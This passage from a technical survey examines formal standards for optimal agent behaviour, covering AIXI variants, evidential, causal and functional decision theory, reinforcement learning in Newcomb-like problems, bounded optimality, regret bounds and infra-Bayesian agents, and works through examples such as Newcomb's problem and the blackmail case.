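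The same gap appears when two AIXI agents meet. The theorems about learning require a "grain of truth", meaning that the prior gives some weight to the true environment. Neither agent's prior gives any weight to an environment that contains the other, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) explains why one cannot simply add the missing policies. If the first agent adds the second's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The second agent must then add this new policy, which may change the second agent's best policy, and so on.

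Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent predicts its own actions by the same method as everything else. They test it in an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the reward always equals the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint predictor assigns to the actual rewards tends to zero, while AIXI's original mixture keeps this probability above a fixed positive level. The joint predictor does worse because it also treats the actions as evidence about which program is running, and an adversary who chooses the actions can exploit this.

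Programs that get stuck leave the joint predictor's probabilities summing to less than 1. The second theorem shows that rescaling them to sum to 1 at every step lets the predictor learn to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether the same holds for random environments is an open problem. Neither theorem shows how well joint AIXI would behave, because it chooses its own actions and might never produce the sequences that the adversary needs.

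### Putting the agent into the world it models

Meulemans and colleagues published a more ambitious repair in November 2025. Their agents consider "universes", each a single program that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. To have a grain of truth, the agent must consider universes containing agents like itself that reason about the same collection of universes.

They achieve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. In 2015, researchers at MIRI had introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. This seems to invite a paradox, because a machine could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering with a fair coin flip, so the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly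 one half, where the rules allow either answer.

Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to agents inside their universes. They also prove that a second kind of oracle exists, which answers questions about the agent's own mixture of universes. With either kind, the universes that suitable agents consider include the one they inhabit, so their predictions about themselves and one another converge to the truth. The second kind is closer to Solomonoff's original method, but it requires all the agents to share a prior and permits only approximate planning over a limited number of steps.

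Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the earlier version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle in the limit. The main limitation of this version, which they consider serious, is that it still assumes an agent with unlimited computing power.

Even with this repair, optimal behaviour still depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues show that any deterministic policy is the agent's best response under some set of dogmatic beliefs. They also prove that, with an unfavourable reference machine, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to settle on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even when its prior contains a grain of truth.

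Being part of the universe could even make dogmatism worse. These agents treat their own actions as evidence about which universe they are in, so an agent might take a departure from its usual policy as a sign that it is in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues could have avoided this by treating each action as an intervention from outside, which provides no such evidence. They didn't, because the two approaches can recommend different actions when the world contains a copy of the agent, and they think agents should take the evidence into account.

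## Defining the best action when others can predict or copy the agent

The choice between treating an action as evidence and treating it as an intervention doesn't arise in an MDP, because the transition probabilities give the result of every action in every state, including actions the agent will never take. For example, they specify what recharging would do even if the battery robot always works instead. A model of the world that contains the robot's own program doesn't include this information. If the program is deterministic, it will take exactly one action, and the model describes only what follows from that action.

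"Take the action with the highest expected utility" is therefore incomplete, as Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). It needs a rule for working out what would happen if the agent did something else. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the missing part as an arrow:

EU(a) = Σ P(a → o) × U(o)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a → o) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a. The rival decision theories share this formula but interpret the arrow differently:

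- Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent did a.
- Causal decision theory uses P(o | do(a)). The "do" operation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets the action to a, recalculates everything the action causes, and leaves the rest of the model alone.
- Functional decision theory uses P(o | do(F = a)), where F is the output of the agent's decision procedure. Everything that depends on this output changes with it, including the behaviour of a copy or an accurate prediction.
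- Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates whole policies. It finds the policy π with the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent's algorithm outputs π, using the agent's probabilities from before it observed anything. The agent then does whatever π prescribes for its actual observation.

The last two are close relatives, since Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that chooses policies.

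Suppose a sensible agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. Conditional probabilities describe what we can infer from learning her choice, but causal and functional decision theorists think that choices should depend on what would happen if she made them.

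### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

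Under evidential reasoning, the agent calculates the expected value of each choice conditional on making it. If the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If the agent takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, since that choice has the higher expected value.

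Causal reasoning starts from the fact that the contents are already fixed. If the opaque box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better for every p. The predictor can usually foresee this reasoning, so an agent that follows it usually leaves with $1,000.

Functional decision theory gives the same values as evidential reasoning, 990,000 and 11,000, for a different reason. The prediction came from a model of the agent's decision procedure, so if the procedure produced a different output, the prediction would probably differ too.

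With these sums, evidential reasoning favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could be this accurate by using statistical patterns in people, and that the rational choice is then to take both boxes. Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts, in which case she could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation.

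This gives her a causal reason to take one box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and cares how much the original receives. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box. If she is the original, taking one box costs her only $1,000. What causal decision theory recommends therefore depends on how the predictor works, which cannot be determined from its success rate.

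Evidential reasoning does worse in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, so it loses the pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer. Causal and functional agents smoke. Some philosophers reply that an agent who already knows her own desires learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice, but agents that follow the versions of evidential theory built on this reply also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

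Self-knowledge does not help in another case, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house is infested and she will refuse. Given the letter, paying means the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But homeowners who would pay on reading the letter are just as likely to have termites as those who would refuse, and they lose an extra $1,000 whenever the rumour is false.

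### One program, two verdicts

The prisoner's dilemma shows most clearly what this disagreement means for a verifier. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players run the same deterministic program and know it.

An agent using causal reasoning assigns some probability p to the other player cooperating and holds it fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. An agent using evidential or functional reasoning takes into account that the two actions must match, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

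A program that cooperates is therefore optimal under the functional definition and falls short by 1 under the causal definition, whatever p is. A program that defects is optimal under the causal definition but not under the functional one. Even a verifier that had proved which action a program outputs would have to choose a definition before calling the program optimal.

Soares and Fallenstein show that the best choice of program depends on when somebody can change it. An engineer who can edit one of the two programs after the copying should make it defect, because the edit doesn't affect the other. An engineer writing the program that both players will run should make it cooperate. Likewise, a causal agent that is about to be copied would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. After the copying, it would see no reason to do so. Soares and Fallenstein conclude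 that developers can't rely on such an agent to repair its own decision theory. Someone who already has its original source code can still use that code to predict it, and by causal reasoning nothing the agent does now can affect those predictions.

The copy need not be exact. If the other player matches the agent's action 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2 to an agent that takes the match into account. Cooperation remains better as long as the chance of a match is above 75%. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, where two random policies agree about 34% of the time. The calculation above depends on the chance that the two players match in this game,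 and agreement on a questionnaire may be a poor guide to that.

### Choosing a policy before looking

Updateless reasoning differs most from the other approaches when the agent has already seen something bad. Suppose a blackmailer has information whose release would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts the victim will pay.

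A causal or evidential agent that receives the threat pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An updateless agent compares policies. An agent that would pay attracts the threat and loses $1,000, while one that would refuse receives the threat only when the blackmailer makes a mistake. If the probability of a mistake is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and is the better policy. Above 0.1%, paying is better. When refusing is the better policy, the updateless agent refuses even after receiving the threat, although it will then lose $1,000,000.

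| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Functional or updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Dilemma against an exact copy | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Termite letter | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Blackmail by a good predictor | pay | pay | refuse |

No two columns of the table match, so an agent that meets one definition of optimal behaviour in every row fails each of the other definitions in at least one row.

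### Supposing that a program does what it does not do

Functional decision theory is especially hard to turn into a usable specification. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, and the sum could not be different. The output of a deterministic decision procedure for a given input is also a mathematical fact. Evaluating an action the procedure does not take therefore requires asking what would be true if that fact were false. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory is that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason this way.

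Their formula avoids the gap by requiring, as an input, a graph of everything that depends on the procedure's output. This graph is easy to draw for an exact copy, but nobody knows how to draw it in general, for example when a predictor has only a rough model of the agent, or when another program resembles the agent's without referring to it. Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but there is no comparable method for logical dependence.

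Soares and Fallenstein examine a version of updateless decision theory that uses proofs instead of a graph. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each policy π, it looks for a proof in arithmetic that the outcome results if the program outputs π. It returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

The difficulty is that a false premise implies every statement. Suppose a program always outputs "low" in a world where "high" earns 3, "medium" earns 2 and "low" earns 1. Arithmetic can prove that the program does not output "medium", so it can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", it earns 3. The search may then return "medium" as the best policy.

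This error cannot occur when the search is evaluating itself. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, the false premise would lead it to choose that policy, which is a contradiction. So if arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof. But a verifier has to evaluate someone else's finished program, whose output may be easy to prove, and the definition is least reliable in those cases.

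Even when the search evaluates itself, it needs an imaginary device to determine which proofs exist, and it has trouble with worlds that involve chance. Predicting accurately can also put it at a disadvantage. Suppose two players each write a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number if the total is at most 10. A person who knows that the search will predict their choice can write 9, and the search then does best by writing 1. Proofs have worked better in restricted settings, where two programs cooperate after proving facts about each other.

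### Schwarz's criticism and the replies

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin with a single payment of $1, and calls refusing insane. People who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but this victim has already received the threat, so, Schwarz writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

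Whether functional agents do better also depends on which people are compared. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse. If the comparison also includes people nobody threatens, purely selfish functional agents may do better, but Schwarz doubts that this is the right test of rational choice.

Schwarz also gives an example in which functional agents are worse off. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "no children", he would probably never have been born. He values even a miserable existence, so he has children and is miserable. A causal agent in his position would not have children and would have a better life.

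Another objection is that supposing a different output from the procedure for this problem may also mean supposing different outputs for other problems. The agent might then choose an action here because of advantages it brings in an unrelated problem.

Schwarz would rather build a causal agent with different preferences. If each player in the dilemma above cares equally about both payoffs, cooperating gives a total of 4 instead of 3 when the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the other defects, so a causal agent cooperates. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would refuse to pay blackmail. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks real agents almost never face it.

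One commenter replied that a functional agent could never face the threat if the predictor were perfect, and would lose less often than it gained if the predictor were imperfect. Schwarz answered that the examples assume fallible predictors, and that the post had already conceded the statistical point. The forum user dxu suggested that the person reading the threat might be a hypothetical version of the victim in the blackmailer's prediction, so that refusing would prevent the real threat. Schwarz was sure of being real and saw no argument that the hypothetical version mattered. Neal's simulated participant could not be sure of being real, but this doubt does not arise when the predictor relies on statistics instead of simulating people.

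Schwarz grants that it makes sense for an engineer who is choosing a decision rule for an agent's whole lifetime to count the threats that the rule will attract. An inspector who certifies a program for release is in the same position, so a standard that evaluates whole policies suits the inspector better than one that evaluates single actions. It does not follow that functional decision theory is the best rule, because the engineer's choice also depends on which situations the agent will meet.

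### Fair problems

Every decision rule is the best one for some problem. For example, if a predictor pays $1,000,000 to everyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet and punishes everyone else, picking alphabetically is the best rule. Leike and Hutter's "buddy" environments similarly favour a particular policy over others. A claim that a decision theory is optimal must therefore exclude some problems.

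Yudkowsky and Soares exclude decision problems they call unfair. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival theory, but they have no formal definition of fairness.

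One obstacle to a definition is that a game can disadvantage a particular agent even when its punishments depend only on the player's action. Suppose someone punishes every player who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, a functional agent. Fiona always loses, while a causal agent might win. A proper comparison would have the causal agent play against a copy of itself, but nobody has a general method for converting one game into the other.

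Schwarz objects that the definition relies on an ambiguous word, "depends". Causal theorists can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because its outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. If "depends" means statistical dependence, evidential decision theory will often do better.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds the same fault in the wider literature, where both sides declare one theory right without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander measures a theory by how well people would do if a whole population were made to follow it, perhaps through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one called personal decision theory, in which each agent should choose the act that she estimates would give her the highest utility. A verifier can check such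 a claim because its measure is defined, but somebody still has to decide whether the measure is the right one.

### What reinforcement learners do

Most trained agents learn their behaviour from rewards, and nobody chooses a decision theory for them. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what such agents learn when the environment responds to their policy. Their model resembles an MDP, except that rewards and transitions can depend on the policy as well as the action. In their example, a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days may avoid accidents while losing little time. But once other drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front of them, and journeys take longer.

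In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the agent's policy, which takes one box with probability p. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p. Always taking one box is therefore the best policy, earning 10, compared with 5 for always taking both.

The standard test of optimality in an MDP, which checks whether a single departure from the policy would earn more, gives the wrong answer here. The best policy is to take one box, which earns 10, but it fails the test because departing once to take both boxes would earn 15. The worst policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5, and it passes because departing once to take one box would earn 0.

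Value-based learners make the same mistake. They estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops trying alternatives has to meet only a weaker condition, which always taking one box also satisfies.

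The result depends on what the predictor predicts. If it predicts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. With the original sums and 99% accuracy, a learner would average about 990,000 from taking one box and 11,000 from taking both, so it would learn to take one. The same learning algorithm can therefore behave like a causal decision theorist against one predictor and like an evidential decision theorist against another.

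Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death, who has predicted its policy, goes to the same one. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot settle on a coin toss. Learners whose probability of choosing an action rises gradually with its estimate reached the best policy in experiments on an uneven version of the problem, provided their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which such a learner almost surely never converges, even though a ratifiable policy exists.

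These theorems concern learners that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid the failures by estimating the value of whole policies, though they do not know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that evaluates whole policies. The agent is infra-Bayesian, meaning that it plans for the worst case where it has no basis for assigning probabilities. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, so taking only the opaque box is best when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy simulated.

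Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so their experiment supports evaluating policies when the environment is known but does not test whether an agent could learn the best policy from experience. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a broader test, which runs an agent through many environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do.

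A trained agent's behaviour can also depend on the decision theory of whoever rewards it. Oesterheld (2019) analyses an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent uses one decision theory to maximise the score, and the overseer uses another to calculate it. Either theory can describe the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation. A verifier who examined only the agent's program could therefore predict the wrong choice.

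## Definitions that machines with limited computation and knowledge can meet

The definitions so far leave out the time an agent spends deciding. AIXI, for example, maximises expected reward as if its calculations took no time. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that even an environment with a short description can take a great deal of computation to predict. An agent that finishes its prediction too late misses the chance to act.

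Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared four standards of rationality in 1995:

- Perfect rationality requires the agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, given what it has observed. Outside trivial environments no machine can do this, because the next observation usually arrives before the machine has finished calculating.
- Calculative rationality requires the agent to produce, eventually, the action that was best when it started to think. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long over a move.
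- Metalevel rationality requires the agent to carry out the best possible calculation before each decision. But choosing what to calculate also takes calculation, and is often harder than the original decision.
- Bounded optimality requires the agent's program to do as well as any program that its machine could run.

### The best program for a given machine

Let M be a machine, E a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility when M runs program l in E. Utility depends on the history of the environment, which continues while the program computes, so a chess program that runs out of time gets the utility of a loss. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V.

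Some program always meets this standard, because a machine M with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the highest expected utility. Perfect rationality may be unattainable on M because it requires the best of all possible rules from observations to actions, and M may have no program that can follow that rule in time. The standard also applies to the program, which is the only part designers control. The program then generates the calculations and the actions.

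The standard is much harder to check than to state. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and a verifier would have to show that none of them does better than the one being checked. Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know the best chess program for such a machine.

They do prove bounded optimality for a simpler agent, a machine that sorts mail. It reads the postcode on each letter and must choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It has several recognition procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for acting on that procedure's answer. A program is a list of these procedures to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the best answer it has so far.

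Suppose there are three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slowest procedure, run alone, finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one gives answers at 2 and 7 seconds, which is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other sequence of these procedures is worth more, so both options are bounded-optimal. An infinitely fast machine could achieve 0.7 with the same procedures, but no change of program would let the slower machine match it.

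In a simulation with 40 neural networks as the procedures, the best list beat the best single network on the same hardware by about 7% when letters arrived every ten seconds. The list's performance hardly changed as arrival times became less regular. The designer may have to learn the networks and their qualities from examples. If each network is within ε of the best for its running time, and each quality estimate is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ.

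These proofs cover only fixed lists of procedures. They don't cover a program that chooses a network after a quick check of the handwriting, and such a program might do better than the "optimal" list.

### Allowing for a faster machine

A slightly faster computer can have a different best program, so results about strict bounded optimality may not carry over from one machine to another. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k, the program running on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine. This must hold in all environments above some level of complexity. Computer scientists compare algorithms in roughly this way. They treat two sorting methods as equally good even if one takes twice as long as the other on every large list.

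The looser standard allows one program to serve many deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. For the mail sorter, it does nothing, runs the two-second procedure twice, and then runs the seven-second one. On a machine four times as fast, the program reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. Its answer is always at least as good as that of the two-procedure list on the original machine. With the deadlines above, the program is worth 0.55, while the best list for the faster machine is worth 0.58.

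Because of the constant k, which could be enormous, a proof of asymptotic bounded optimality gives no assurance about how well the agent will perform on the machine it actually runs on.

Some standards do not require finding a best program. Herbert Simon studied agents that "satisfice", meaning that they stop at the first solution above a preset level, and Foster proposes this idea as a basis for judging whether agents built on language models are correct. A verifier can check whether a program meets a threshold by examining that program alone, but somebody has to choose the threshold. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines the threshold relative to the optimum. Its "bounded agent" has a failure rate and a maximum goal depth, which limits how many sub-goals a task may combine. If the failure rate is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal within that depth with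 probability 0.8, the bounded agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The agent may fail completely at goals beyond the maximum depth.

### What a regret bound promises

Agents also lack knowledge, and a regret bound allows them time to acquire it. An agent meets this specification if its expected regret after T steps is at most f(T) in every environment of a given class. If f(T) grows more slowly than T, the average expected regret per step tends to zero.

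Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and f(T) is 10 times the square root of T. The agent then loses on average at most 0.01 per step over a million steps, and at most 0.1 per step over 10,000. Over 100 steps the bound is 1 per step, which an agent that earned nothing would satisfy. A verifier therefore needs to know the constants in f as well as its rate of growth.

Irreversible mistakes make such a bound impossible without further assumptions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the standard example "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it picks the left action with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T when heaven is on the left and pT when heaven is on the right. For any p, at least one of these is T/2 or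 more, so no agent can keep its regret growing more slowly than T in both environments.

Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, either because somebody periodically resets it or because it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so an agent stuck where every policy does badly counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't compensate for a crash by driving well afterwards.

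Another option is to give the agent knowledge in advance, such as a list of the catastrophic actions or one policy that is certainly safe. A third is to let it ask a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either keep asking forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can learn it safely while asking less and less often.

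The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds with infinitely many states. The agent assumes that what it learned in one state carries over to similar states, and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Its regret against the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T.

However, the bound on regret after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but would guarantee very little about a robot that learned from raw video.

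The agent also learns to do only about as well as its mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2019 result by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy shows that an agent can surpass an imperfect mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of states.

An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies this case and finds that the agent must be cautious from the start, because any learner that always acts in the first round, whatever it sees, can suffer infinite expected regret. A cautious learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than time if its inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. But no learner can achieve this if every input is far from anything familiar, because there is no safe way to find out which actions help.

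### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy's *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* describes a research programme that aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents, using regret bounds as one of its main tools. According to Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, hopes eventually to prove that AI alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions.

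The programme starts from AIXI, which has no guarantee in any particular environment. Traps such as hell are one obstacle to such a guarantee, and passwords are another. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after entering a 20-bit password, and can try as often as it likes. Nothing it does is irreversible, and a short program describes the environment, yet the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. A regret bound therefore can't promise that an agent will learn every simple environment quickly. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random, like the roll of a die, instead of as something the agent should have learned.

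A more basic obstacle, which learning theorists call nonrealizability, is that the true environment may not be in the agent's class of hypotheses. An agent can use only hypotheses that it has the resources to compute with, and the real world contains people and other machines at least as complicated as the agent. If the class omits the true environment, the assumptions φ of a verification theorem are false.

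*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well what happens when the robot pushes a cup, but not how the people in the house behave, which may depend on what the robot did last week.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, allows a hypothesis to say nothing about the parts it can't predict. For each action, the hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, with no weights to indicate which is more likely. Nature may pick any distribution in the set, and may pick a different one next time. The agent scores an action by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, then chooses the action with the highest score:

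best action = the action a that maximises [ the minimum over μ in M(a) of E_μ(utility) ]

Here M(a) is the set of distributions for action a, and E_μ is the average under the distribution μ.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup through the hall or the kitchen, and earns a reward of 1 if the cup arrives intact. The chance of success is 0.5 in the hall and between 0.3 and 0.9 in the kitchen, depending on what people do. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over that range. If the prior is uniform, the expected reward in the kitchen is 0.6, so the agent chooses the kitchen. An infra-Bayesian agent compares 0.5 with the kitchen's worst case of 0.3 and chooses the hall.

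Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this guaranteed value, which is 0.5 per trip. If the agent has only this hypothesis, the standard is undemanding. A robot that always used the hall would have no regret even if the kitchen was nearly always clear. The standard is stricter when the agent has several hypotheses. Suppose one of them is that the chance of success in the kitchen is between 0.8 and 0.9, and this is true. The broader hypothesis is also true, and an agent with low regret against both must earn nearly 0.8 per trip. The agent has to exploit whatever regularities its hypotheses can express, but it doesn't need a complete model of the people.

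Appel and Kosoy study environments like an MDP, except that nature can choose the transition probabilities from a set. They prove a regret bound that grows as the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the previous bound grew as the two-thirds power. Their algorithm is too slow to run on large problems.

Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of traps, which is how an agent should act when some actions have irrevocable consequences. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls this a big open question and notes that neither theory has a good answer.

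### The May 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues' agent chose well in Newcomb's problem when it knew the predictor's accuracy. They also tested it on bandit problems, which are repeated choices between levers, or "arms", that pay out at random. When they first gave the agent a single weighted set of hypotheses that left nothing unspecified, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in all four environments they tried, as the theory predicts.

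The next example used two arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would do the same, so the example shows only that some other priors would lead to a worse choice. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling the second arm however often the first paid out, because an adversary could be luring it into switching.

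In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often was a trap, because it also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave rewards more often, but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table, which always took the action that looked best, also had a prior over whether the world was risky.

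| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but it avoided the disaster that followed from a badly wrong prior. This protection increased its regret in safe worlds. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls, in which case a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times.

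The researchers told the agent that risky worlds were possible and what they looked like. Assuming the worst over a set of hypotheses doesn't protect against a danger missing from the set. The catastrophe was also only a large negative reward, and the run continued afterwards, so the agent never faced an inescapable trap like hell. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, and that it can handle only small, single-step problems.

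### When a learner can also be fast

A regret bound can be achievable in principle but require more computation than any practical computer can do. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) examines when this happens in robust bandit problems. In these problems, an adversary secretly picks one hypothesis from a known class. In each round, the learner chooses an arm, the adversary picks any distribution that the hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees the outcome. Regret is measured against the best value that the true hypothesis guarantees.

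Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for one case. In this case, the possible arms and the possible outcomes each fill a ball (a disc, a sphere or a higher-dimensional equivalent), the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. A further condition rules out equations whose solutions only touch the edge of the ball.

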